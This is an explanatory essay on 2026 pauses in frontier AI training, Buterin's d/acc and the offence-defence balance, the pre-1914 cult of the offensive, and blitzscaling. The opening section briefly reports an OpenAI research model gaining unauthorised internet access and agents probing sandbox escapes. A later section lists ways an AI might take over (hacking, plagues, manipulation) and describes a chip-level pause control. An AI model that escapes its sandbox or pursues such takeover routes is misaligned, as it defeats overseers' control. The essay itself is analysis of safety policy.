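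Employees of leading AI companies took up the idea in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI progress should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspected a commercial motive, since an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

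Trump and Huang opposed a slowdown, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need one, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

OpenAI's next pause was broader but short. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September. It then blocked internet access, used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of their restricted environments, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later disclosed several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI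 was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi.

Anthropic was also moving fast while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay runs from November until at least January.

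According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some but not all of the lost time, which is a small-scale example of an overhang.

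Six weeks is short compared with the delays in Gan's model. In that model, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, so six weeks would reduce it by a little over a quarter. Anthropic is putting a much smaller share of its computing power into safety research.

Anthropic has also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to build its successors for the first 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait longer because he fears full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI progress couldn't yet sustain its own acceleration. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The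 actual figure was about 9 per cent, but it has been rising.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. OpenAI had also suggested that companies publish how well their models predict text, as a measure of how fast frontier AI was advancing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) expressed reservations about both companies' plans and complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In early December the limits were still proposals, OpenAI was training its best models again, and Anthropic was still waiting.

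Google kept releasing models throughout. Freedom Bunker counts four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, and reports that Google claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have trained that model before Anthropic's delay could have helped it. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, so Amodei's September call for a slowdown hadn't deterred investors, though they bought before he announced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic does lose its place because of the delay, that will show in 2027, when the postponed model would have been on sale.

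## Speeding up some technologies and not others

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it slowed its work on the model's abilities and sped up its work on safety and security. Some people recommend the same approach for technology in general, because they think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, he wanted to develop vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors faster and delay biological weapons as long as possible. The principle could work even if Barnett and colleagues are right that every decisive technology arrives eventually, because people would only need to change the order in which technologies arrive.

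Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 16, and each year between the two carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The table shows the effect of speeding up some or all of this work.

| What speeds up | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 10 | year 16 | 6 | 11% |
| Everything, twofold | year 5 | year 8 | 3 | 6% |
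| Only the danger, twofold | year 5 | year 16 | 11 | 20% |
| Only the defence, twofold | year 10 | year 8 | 0 | 0% |

Accelerationists can point to the second row, a small version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. Critics of the AI race fear the scenario in the third. Delaying the danger by six years would protect people as well as bringing the defence forward by six. Real defences are rarely complete, so some risk would remain in every row.

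Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They contrast technologies that increase risk with three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less harmful, a defensive technology protects people from its effects, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For coal power, these could be a filter on the chimney, an air purifier in a nearby house and a solar panel. Alignment research would count as a safety technology because it changes the AI itself. To apply the principle, people must be able to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

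### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does great harm, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit reliably leads people to develop the right technologies. He argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to pay for the research.

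Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The emphasis on decentralisation is his main addition to Bostrom's principle. He complains that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it wisely. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether people would rather have one organisation monopolise advanced AI for a decade or have everyone wait ten years for it. On each platform he tried three possible monopolists, including a company and a government, and most respondents chose to wait in all nine cases. The polls are weak evidence about the general public, because Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money, as the scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023).

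Buterin also thinks that free societies do better where defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent while it left most power to its cantons. Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not a free society, so easy defence isn't enough by itself.

He sorts defensive technologies first by whether they protect atoms or bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale:

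- **Large:** infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war.
- **Small:** protection against disease, such as vaccines, air filters and tests that detect viruses in waste water.

He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is:

- **Easy (cyber defence):** secure phones and browsers, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
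- **Hard (information defence):** Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users who normally disagree both find them helpful, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin added another axis, from surviving to thriving. He noted that many tools help people do both. Solar panels and batteries keep a village running when the grid fails, and they also make the village richer.

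### Cleaning indoor air

Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped set up with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency, pays for research on air filters and on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs. Public-health researchers often estimate the effect of cleaner air with the Wells-Riley equation:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−qpt/Q)

Here q is the number of infectious doses a sick person breathes out per hour, p is the volume of air each other person breathes in per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the volume of clean air supplied per hour.

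In a hypothetical classroom, one sick pupil breathes out 20 infectious doses an hour for six hours, and 25 others each breathe in half a cubic metre of air an hour. If the room gets 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour, each of the 25 has a 14 per cent chance of infection, so three or four will probably catch the disease that day. If filters raise the supply to 1,600 cubic metres an hour, the chance falls to under 4 per cent and the expected number of infections falls to just below one. A disease dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average, though the pupil could also infect people at home or on the following day.

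Clean air has most of the features that Buterin looks for. It works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, including artificial ones. A school can install air filters without waiting for the government, and the filters can't be used to infect anyone. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filters have already slowed the virus so much that it disappears even though only 60 per cent of people wear masks and stay at home in response to warnings from their air testers or personal tests.

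But a filter could still help an attacker indirectly, because a government that had protected only its own buildings would have less to fear from releasing a virus. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 out of a similar worry that a country able to block its rival's missiles might be more willing to strike first. So whether a technology is defensive depends partly on who has it. That is a good reason for Balvi's rule that the projects it funds must be open source, which lets anybody copy them.

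### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the available technology. People often misjudge it, as Europe's generals did before 1914, partly because new uses for a technology are found after its invention. Ransomware gangs, for example, lock their victims' files with encryption, a technology that looks purely defensive. The balance can also change as both sides get better at the same thing.

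Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this second effect in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. If defenders fix whatever they find, the number left for attackers to use is, on average,

100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If the chance is 10 per cent, attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. If better AI raises it to 50 per cent for both sides, they have 25, but at 90 per cent they have 9 again, and at 99 per cent only about one. Improving AI for both sides can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. But one flaw may be enough for an attacker, and the calculation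 assumes that defenders immediately fix the flaws they find.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI can help both defenders and attackers in cybersecurity. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted software flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It said that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that a few of the attacks had succeeded.

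In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but it turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, even with some of the browser's defences removed. By April, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working attacks in a similar test. Anthropic offered Mythos first to companies that maintain important software so that they could repair it before attackers had a comparable model. When it announced this, though, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. All these figures come from Anthropic.

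Defenders now seem to struggle most with repairing flaws, because AI finds them faster than people can fix them. A browser company can update most of its users' software within days, while a hospital may run the same outdated scanner for ten years. AI could therefore help large software companies defend their products while helping attackers break into hospitals. Buterin has higher hopes for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. Such a proof can rule out a class of flaws before anyone installs the software, provided the specification is correct.

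### Verdon's objections

Buterin and Verdon argued about this on the a16z crypto show in 2026. Buterin said he didn't oppose AGI but thought it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. According to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon replied that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people get ahead. The article doesn't quote Verdon, so it is only a rough guide to what he said.

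Buterin's experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that competition spreads power by itself. More than 70 per cent of the network once depended on a single program, Prysm, and that share fell below 45 per cent only because people worked to reduce it. He expects AI to be harder to keep decentralised, because a system that could improve itself might quickly get far ahead of the others. The same article notes that only a few companies can afford the chips needed to train the most capable models, which is a problem for Buterin's decentralised software as well as for Verdon's faith in competition.

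Accelerationists also ask who would choose which technologies to speed up. Verdon and bayeslord argue in their notes that society is too complex for anyone to steer, and that would apply to a committee that ranked inventions by how defensive they were. Buterin mostly avoids such a committee. He wants many donors, engineers and communities to choose for themselves, and he has helped design ways for them to fund projects together, including quadratic funding, which gives more matching money to projects with many small donors than to those with a few large ones. When he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding, many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much worse at deciding what to oppose than what to support, which is a reason to rely more on funding good technologies than on banning bad ones.

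Defensive technologies still need funding. Nielsen points out that safety is a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and that d/acc doesn't explain how to make it more profitable. The companies that made Covid vaccines captured almost none of the vaccines' value, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Andreessen cites the small share of value that innovators keep as proof that markets are generous, but that small share also discourages companies from developing a vaccine against a pandemic that may never come. Some investors are trying to fund defensive work anyway. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme that supported founders of defensive start-ups for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

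Another objection is that most technologies have both protective and harmful uses. Nielsen notes that countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. Buterin answers that unclear cases don't make a principle useless, just as people still value freedom although they disagree about whether taxes reduce it. Air filters are easy to classify as protective and viruses as harmful, but AI is one of the unclear cases. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI safer. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, and so helped start the current AI race.

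Accelerationists can also argue that favouring some fields would slow progress overall, since a discovery in one often helps another. Buterin partly agrees, writing that slowing even one sector is risky because sectors are so interconnected. Most of his d/acc proposals are for more spending on defence, which needn't slow anything down, so this objection applies mainly to the limits he would put on AI.

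### If superintelligence comes soon

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his plan would be fine if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it might be only six years away, too soon for defences to be ready. They think people must also slow the dangerous technology down.

He responds in *d/acc* with two kinds of regulation. The first is legal liability for harm. He would put it on users where possible, which would encourage companies to build tools that do what people ask instead of independent agents. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also consider holding developers liable, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hacked and used to cause a catastrophe. Making owners liable would encourage everyone to secure their computers, but it would also punish some of the victims.

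If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stopped them unless three international bodies all approved their use each week. Ordinary laptops wouldn't need the component. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. When Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that building this "pause button" would be better than slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

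The scheme fits awkwardly with Buterin's distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI. A government could also stockpile older chips that lacked the component. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do about five years after the supercomputer first does it. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they have since GPT-2, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power in about two and a half years and a 99 per cent cut in about five. Research would probably slow during the pause, however, so this could take longer.

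Buterin would use the time to strengthen defences against the ways he lists that an AI might take over, which are hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people. But a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. His reassuring examples, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, also involve problems that people had decades to fix after noticing them. He doubts that humans using ordinary tools could hold their own against superintelligence in the long run, and he hopes that they will merge with it, starting with devices that connect brains to computers. Nielsen is more pessimistic, because he thinks technology gives control to the people who make the tools, and few people can modify even an open-source browser.

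Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple ways to destroy civilisation that nobody has discovered yet, like the black balls in Bostrom's urn. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he suspects that the only protection is never to discover them, so people would have to decide which research to avoid without knowing what they would find.

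## The doctrine of the offensive before 1914

People easily misjudge whether a weapon helps attackers or defenders, and the best-studied case is Europe before the First World War. In the decades before 1914, armies acquired magazine rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery, which made crossing open ground towards an enemy far more dangerous. Yet every major European army planned to open the next war with an attack. In the same 1984 issue of the journal *International Security*, the American political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder called this faith in attack the cult of the offensive. The French commander Joseph Joffre had already used the phrase in his memoirs.

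### What French officers taught

The French version, *attaque à outrance* (attack pushed to the limit), was the most extreme. Its teachers started from a sensible observation by Charles Ardant du Picq, a colonel who died in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. He had argued that armies rarely destroy each other in hand-to-hand fighting, because one side usually loses its nerve and runs first. Modern rifles made nerve even more important, because soldiers had to spread out to survive and an officer could no longer watch every man and make him advance.

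Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college from 1895 and commanded the Allied armies in 1918, told his students that a general loses a battle when he believes he has lost it. Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, who headed the general staff's operations section, went further in two lectures in 1911. He thought that scouting ahead and protecting the flanks before attacking gave the enemy time to act first. He believed a sudden attack with all available forces was safer, because an enemy busy defending himself can't carry out his own plan.

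The doctrine was meant as an answer to firepower. Infantry who lay down to shoot back might stay under fire for hours. If they kept moving, they would cross the dangerous ground sooner and might frighten the defenders into running. French officers also remembered 1870. At Gravelotte that August, French riflemen in strong positions killed or wounded about 20,000 Germans and lost far fewer men. But their commander, Marshal Bazaine, never counter-attacked. He withdrew into the fortress of Metz, where his whole army surrendered two months later.

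Some arguments for the offensive were much worse than others. Foch claimed that better guns were bound to help the attacker, and *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) quotes the proof he offered. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

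But the attackers fire two-thirds of the bullets in both cases, and the proof ignores cover. Suppose the attackers need ten minutes to cross open ground, and a shot has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a man in the open but only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a man in a trench. At one shot a minute, about 1,900 attackers reach the trench and face 980 defenders. At ten shots a minute, about 1,080 attackers face 850 defenders, so faster guns have removed most of the attackers' numerical advantage.

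### The warnings

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had financed Russian railways, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He predicted that everyone would dig in and that a soldier would need his spade as much as his rifle. Neither side would win quickly, so the war would last until hunger and revolution ended it. He hoped governments would see that such a war was suicidal and avoid it. When he lectured to British officers in London in 1901, many of them objected that he had left out morale.

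Van Evera lists four recent wars that had shown the strength of defence, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. In the last, Japanese infantry attacked Russian trenches and machine guns at Port Arthur and lost nearly 60,000 men killed and wounded, but they took the port, and Japan won the war. European observers noticed both the losses and the fact that the side that kept attacking had won. The Russo-Japanese War was a poor guide to a war in Europe, though, because Russia was fighting at the end of a single railway line thousands of miles long.

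### The two plans

Germany expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, its chief of staff until 1888, eventually planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, who held the post from 1891 to 1905, reversed this. Russia was vast and slow to mobilise, so he wanted to send nearly the whole army against France, win in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail. Since French forts blocked the direct route, his right wing would march through neutral Belgium and around the French army.

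Schlieffen had planned to cross the Netherlands as well as Belgium. His successor, the elder Moltke's nephew, dropped the Dutch route, which left the army a narrow path past the Belgian fortress of Liège. The Germans needed Liège's railway tunnels and bridges intact, so they had to take the city before the Belgians could prepare its defences.

France's Plan XVII, which Joffre's staff completed in 1913, sent most of the army to the eastern frontier. Joffre later described it as a plan for assembling troops, with no fixed idea beyond "a full determination to take the offensive".

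### August 1914

French troops in blue coats and red trousers advanced into Lorraine on 14 August, and the Germans drove them back six days later. Joffre then attacked in the Ardennes, where he expected the enemy to be weak. On 22 August, in fog and thick woods, his men met German columns of about equal strength. A division of colonial infantry lost about two-thirds of its men at the village of Rossignol. By the usual estimate, 27,000 French soldiers died that day, more than on any other day in French history.

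Holger Herwig, in *The Marne, 1914* (2009), cites the French official history's totals of 206,515 men lost in August and 213,445 in September, including the wounded, missing and captured. The Strategy Bridge's *A Cult of Lethality?* (2018) puts French casualties under Plan XVII and in the frontier battles at nearly a million, but that is close to the total for all of 1914.

These losses had other causes besides the doctrine. Joffre underestimated German numbers because he didn't expect reserve divisions in the front line, and his army had few heavy guns to match German howitzers. But Grandmaison, who died of wounds in February 1915, had advised attacking without careful scouting, which made both problems worse.

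The German attack failed as well. French and British troops stopped it on the Marne in early September, and by the end of the year both sides had dug in from Switzerland to the sea, much as Bloch had predicted. France lost more men in the first two months of the First World War than in any later two months.

### How belief in easy attack could cause a war

Van Evera argues that the cult of the offensive helped cause the war as well as its losses. He reasons that when attack is easy, small advantages in numbers matter more. For example, if two countries have 100 divisions each and one mobilises first, it might for a few days have 100 ready against 90. The extra ten divisions make little difference if attackers need three times as many men as defenders, but they could win the war if attackers need only a slight edge. A government that believes attack is easy therefore has more reason to move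 first, to fear a rival's growth and to hide its plans.

He finds all of this in July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany supported Austria's threats against Serbia, and Russia backed Serbia. Leaders measured delay in days or even hours. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Russian ministers feared that Germany would mobilise in secret and hoped to do so themselves, but red posters announced the Russian call-up, and the German ambassador brought one to their foreign ministry.

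Governments usually noticed each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded in a day or two, so Van Evera calculates that a government could gain two to four days at most by moving first. He calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure". Not every government tried to move first, and at the end of July France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that nobody could accuse it of starting the war.

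The evidence that Germany feared a closing window of opportunity is stronger. Russia had begun to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and was building railways towards the German border. According to Germany's foreign secretary, the younger Moltke told him in May 1914 that Russia would be too strong in two or three years, and proposed provoking a war while Germany could still win. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Van Evera argues that German leaders could have accepted a larger Russian army if they had trusted their defences to stop it.

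Mobilisation plans helped to spread the war. Russia had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and its generals warned that an improvised one would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. So the Tsar ordered a general mobilisation, although the Germans seem to have decided to attack after hearing only of a partial Russian mobilisation. Germany's plan combined mobilisation with attack, because its troops had to surprise Liège. The general staff kept that operation so secret that Chancellor Bethmann apparently didn't know about it. British leaders therefore didn't realise that German mobilisation meant war. They thought diplomacy could continue after the armies had mobilised, and put little pressure on Russia to wait.

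Van Evera thinks that if leaders had understood the strength of defence, the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed minor. His theory is harder to confirm outside 1914. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found "decidedly mixed" support for the idea that easy attack causes war. In its favour, the major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible, and neighbours, who can reach each other easily, fight more often than distant states. But eighteenth-century Europe had many wars even though its fortresses made conquest slow.

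### Why armies preferred to attack

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, attributes the doctrine to armies' interests as organisations, which could lead officers to prefer attack without wanting a war. An attacker chooses the time and place, so staff officers can plan a campaign down to individual trains, while a defender has to prepare for whatever the enemy might do. An attacking army also needs more men and longer training, which justifies a bigger budget. A quick victory brings officers more prestige than a stalemate behind fortifications. And civilians find it hard to interfere in a fast, complicated campaign that only the general staff understands.

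Armies nearly always have such interests, so Snyder also had to explain why the bias became so strong before 1914. He attributes it to weak civilian control. While Otto von Bismarck was chancellor, the elder Moltke planned to defend in the west. Schlieffen made his far more ambitious plan after Bismarck left office, and no later chancellor seriously challenged it.

The French army clashed with republican politicians after the Dreyfus affair, in which it had convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason. The politicians wanted to shorten military service and rely more on reservists. Officers replied that reservists might hold a fort, but only long-serving soldiers had the training and spirit to attack. An offensive doctrine therefore helped protect the professional army from reform.

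This fits the French case well, but the army's self-interest is hard to separate from its memory of Metz. An army's interests also don't always favor attack. After losing so many men in the First World War, the French army adopted a largely defensive doctrine, and German tanks defeated it in 1940.

### Whether the plans made sense

In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) objects that the great powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. If France had only guarded its frontier, Germany could have left a small force there, beaten Russia with the rest of its army and then turned on France. Russia likewise had to threaten Austria if it wanted to protect Serbia. On this view, the plans followed from political commitments and would have made sense even to generals with no special preference for attack.

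Events in 1914 support him. Russia invaded East Prussia in August, before its army was fully ready, partly to help France. The younger Moltke responded by sending two army corps east from Belgium. They arrived too late for the German victory at Tannenberg and were also missing from the battle on the Marne.

Sagan also thinks the Schlieffen Plan looks foolish mainly in hindsight, since German troops came within about 25 miles of Paris. Van Evera had already argued that the plan nearly succeeded only because the French plan was equally foolish, and that a French army on the defensive would have smashed the Germans at the frontier.

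The two disagree partly about how strong defence was, which differed between fronts. In 1915 Germany did roughly what the elder Moltke had recommended, defending in the west and attacking in the east. Its trenches held in the west. In the east, where the front was much longer and the Russians were short of shells, German and Austrian troops advanced about 300 miles and took all of Russian Poland. France therefore had good reason to doubt that Russia could hold out alone. But Russia kept fighting for two more years, so even a successful attack didn't produce the quick victory Schlieffen had wanted.

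Sagan's own explanation of the war gives more weight to Britain. He thinks Britain could probably have deterred Germany by threatening, early in the crisis, to intervene. Van Evera partly excuses the British because German secrecy left them little time to understand what was happening.

The American military historian Antulio Echevarria defends the officers on different grounds. In *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002), he argues that they wanted soldiers brave enough to use powerful new weapons, and that they had sound reasons for this after the Russo-Japanese War. He denies that they thought courage alone could defeat machine guns. German officers had worked on the problem for decades. In the 1870s, according to StrategyPage's review of Echevarria's book on them, they wanted artillery to silence the defender's guns first and then support the infantry's final attack.

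This answers the caricature of stupid generals well, but it is a weaker answer to Van Evera, who recognises that some officers understood firepower. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, for example, wrote that defence was the stronger form of fighting but thought attack far superior in the conduct of a whole war. An army that had learned to take a trench could still be unable to conquer France in six weeks.

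### Whether German leaders expected a short war

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, makes the most radical criticism. Using research in German records that became available after the Cold War, he concludes that Germany's leaders expected a long and bloody war and started it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. He denies that they misjudged modern warfare, lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, a mistake about the strength of attack can't explain their decision.

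Lieber also suggests that the mistake became such a popular explanation because scholars from the late 1960s to the 1980s looked to 1914 for parallels with the American and Soviet arms build-up. Van Evera did so openly, and ended his article by warning against nuclear strategies that aimed to destroy the other side's missiles.

The younger Moltke did tell the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Lieber's claim that Germany had no blueprint for a quick victory is less secure. It follows Terence Zuber's 1999 argument that Schlieffen's famous memorandum was never a real war plan, and several historians have disputed this.

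There is also evidence that the Germans expected to win quickly. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, though a speech to soldiers shows little about what he believed. Bavaria's envoy in Berlin provided better evidence when he privately reported that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Germany also went to war without a serious plan for feeding its people through a long blockade. Its leaders may have feared a long war and gambled on a short one. In *World War I*, a history for American officers, Lacey and Jones (2026) still maintain that most of Europe's elites expected a short, decisive war.

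### What survives

Historians may never settle these questions, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* remarks that every consensus on the subject has been short-lived. The case against French tactics is still strong. The Strategy Bridge reasonably concludes that it is an exaggeration to blame the war on naive leaders with foolish doctrines, but that the doctrines were deeply flawed and cost a great many lives. Echevarria's work makes it hard to argue that officers simply ignored firepower.

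Van Evera's argument about closing windows has held up better than his argument about striking first, which he made cautiously. He claims that his theory applies whether Germany was aggressive or frightened, because a belief in easy conquest would encourage an aggressor and alarm a nervous neighbour. That is plausible, but if Lieber is right that German leaders expected a terrible war and wanted it anyway, a greater appreciation of the strength of defence might not have stopped them.

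The offensive plans left governments with fewer choices in the crisis. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked the younger Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. His staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern campaign the year before.

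## How critics compare technological acceleration with offensive doctrines

Some technology investors compared their own approach to that of an attacking army before critics used the comparison against them. *Blitzscaling* (2018), by Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh, advises start-ups to grow at top speed and accept the waste and mistakes that follow. The name comes from the blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", which the book credits to Heinz Guderian, a German general whose tanks helped defeat France in 1940.

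### What Hoffman and Yeh took from Guderian

In a 2016 interview with Harvard Business Review, Hoffman said he was uneasy about the word's history but found the parallel instructive. He explained that armies had usually stayed close to their supplies, which kept them slow. An army that carried only what it needed could surprise its enemy, but at some point it had to turn back or go on without a supply line, and if it went on, it would either win big or lose big.

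A company that blitzscales takes the same gamble with money. In 2000 PayPal, where Hoffman was an executive, was growing by 5 per cent a day, doubling about every two weeks. It let people pay by credit card for free and covered the 3 per cent card charge itself, so the faster it grew, the more money it lost. But it soon had enough users to start charging businesses, and eBay bought it for 1.5 billion dollars.

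Hoffman and Yeh recommend blitzscaling, which puts fast growth ahead of efficiency, only under certain conditions. The market has to be very large, and being large has to give the company a lasting advantage, usually because a service becomes more useful as more people join it. It also needs a cheap way to reach customers and a good margin on each sale once it has grown.

The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh's book *Blitzscaling* at length in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. In one passage, Hoffman and Yeh write that a fast company keeps its competitors "gasping simply to keep up", which leaves them less time for strategies of their own. In 1911, Grandmaison made much the same argument to French officers about the enemy.

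Guderian's victory is a questionable model, though. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995) that the German army had no settled doctrine of blitzkrieg in 1940. Only ten of its divisions in the west were tank divisions, and most of the army moved on foot. Guderian's superiors ordered him to halt because he was too far ahead of the infantry, and he got round the order by calling his next advance a reconnaissance. In Frieser's view, the Germans planned a real blitzkrieg only later, for the invasion of the Soviet Union, which failed.

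### The case against blitzscaling

Tim O'Reilly, who founded a technology publishing company, calls blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy" in *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy*. He objects that people study the winners and forget everyone else. For every PayPal, he writes, hundreds or thousands of companies grew just as recklessly and never found a way to make money.

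O'Reilly's main example is Uber. Sunil Paul thought of a taxi service in which people drive their own cars, and launched it as Sidecar in 2012. Travis Kalanick, the head of Uber, said such a service would be illegal, but then copied it. By 2015 Uber had raised $7.3 billion, and Sidecar had closed after raising $35.5 million. Uber then competed with rivals in America, China and South-East Asia at the same time. O'Reilly compares this overreach to Guderian's methods, which worked in Poland and France but failed in Russia.

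O'Reilly wrote before Uber went public in 2019, when it was losing billions. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, but one eventual success doesn't answer a complaint about counting only winners. O'Reilly's own career is a better test of whether speed secures a lead. His company released an early web server for Windows. Netscape, which Andreessen co-founded, overtook it with tens of millions of dollars in venture capital, then lost badly to Microsoft.

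Farrell worries about applying blitzscaling to government. He lists six features of DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in Washington in 2025. Hoffman and Yeh recommend five of them in their book, including tolerating mistakes, relying on a small elite team and moving before opponents can react. The sixth is hostility to regulation, which Farrell attributes to the practice of companies like Uber.

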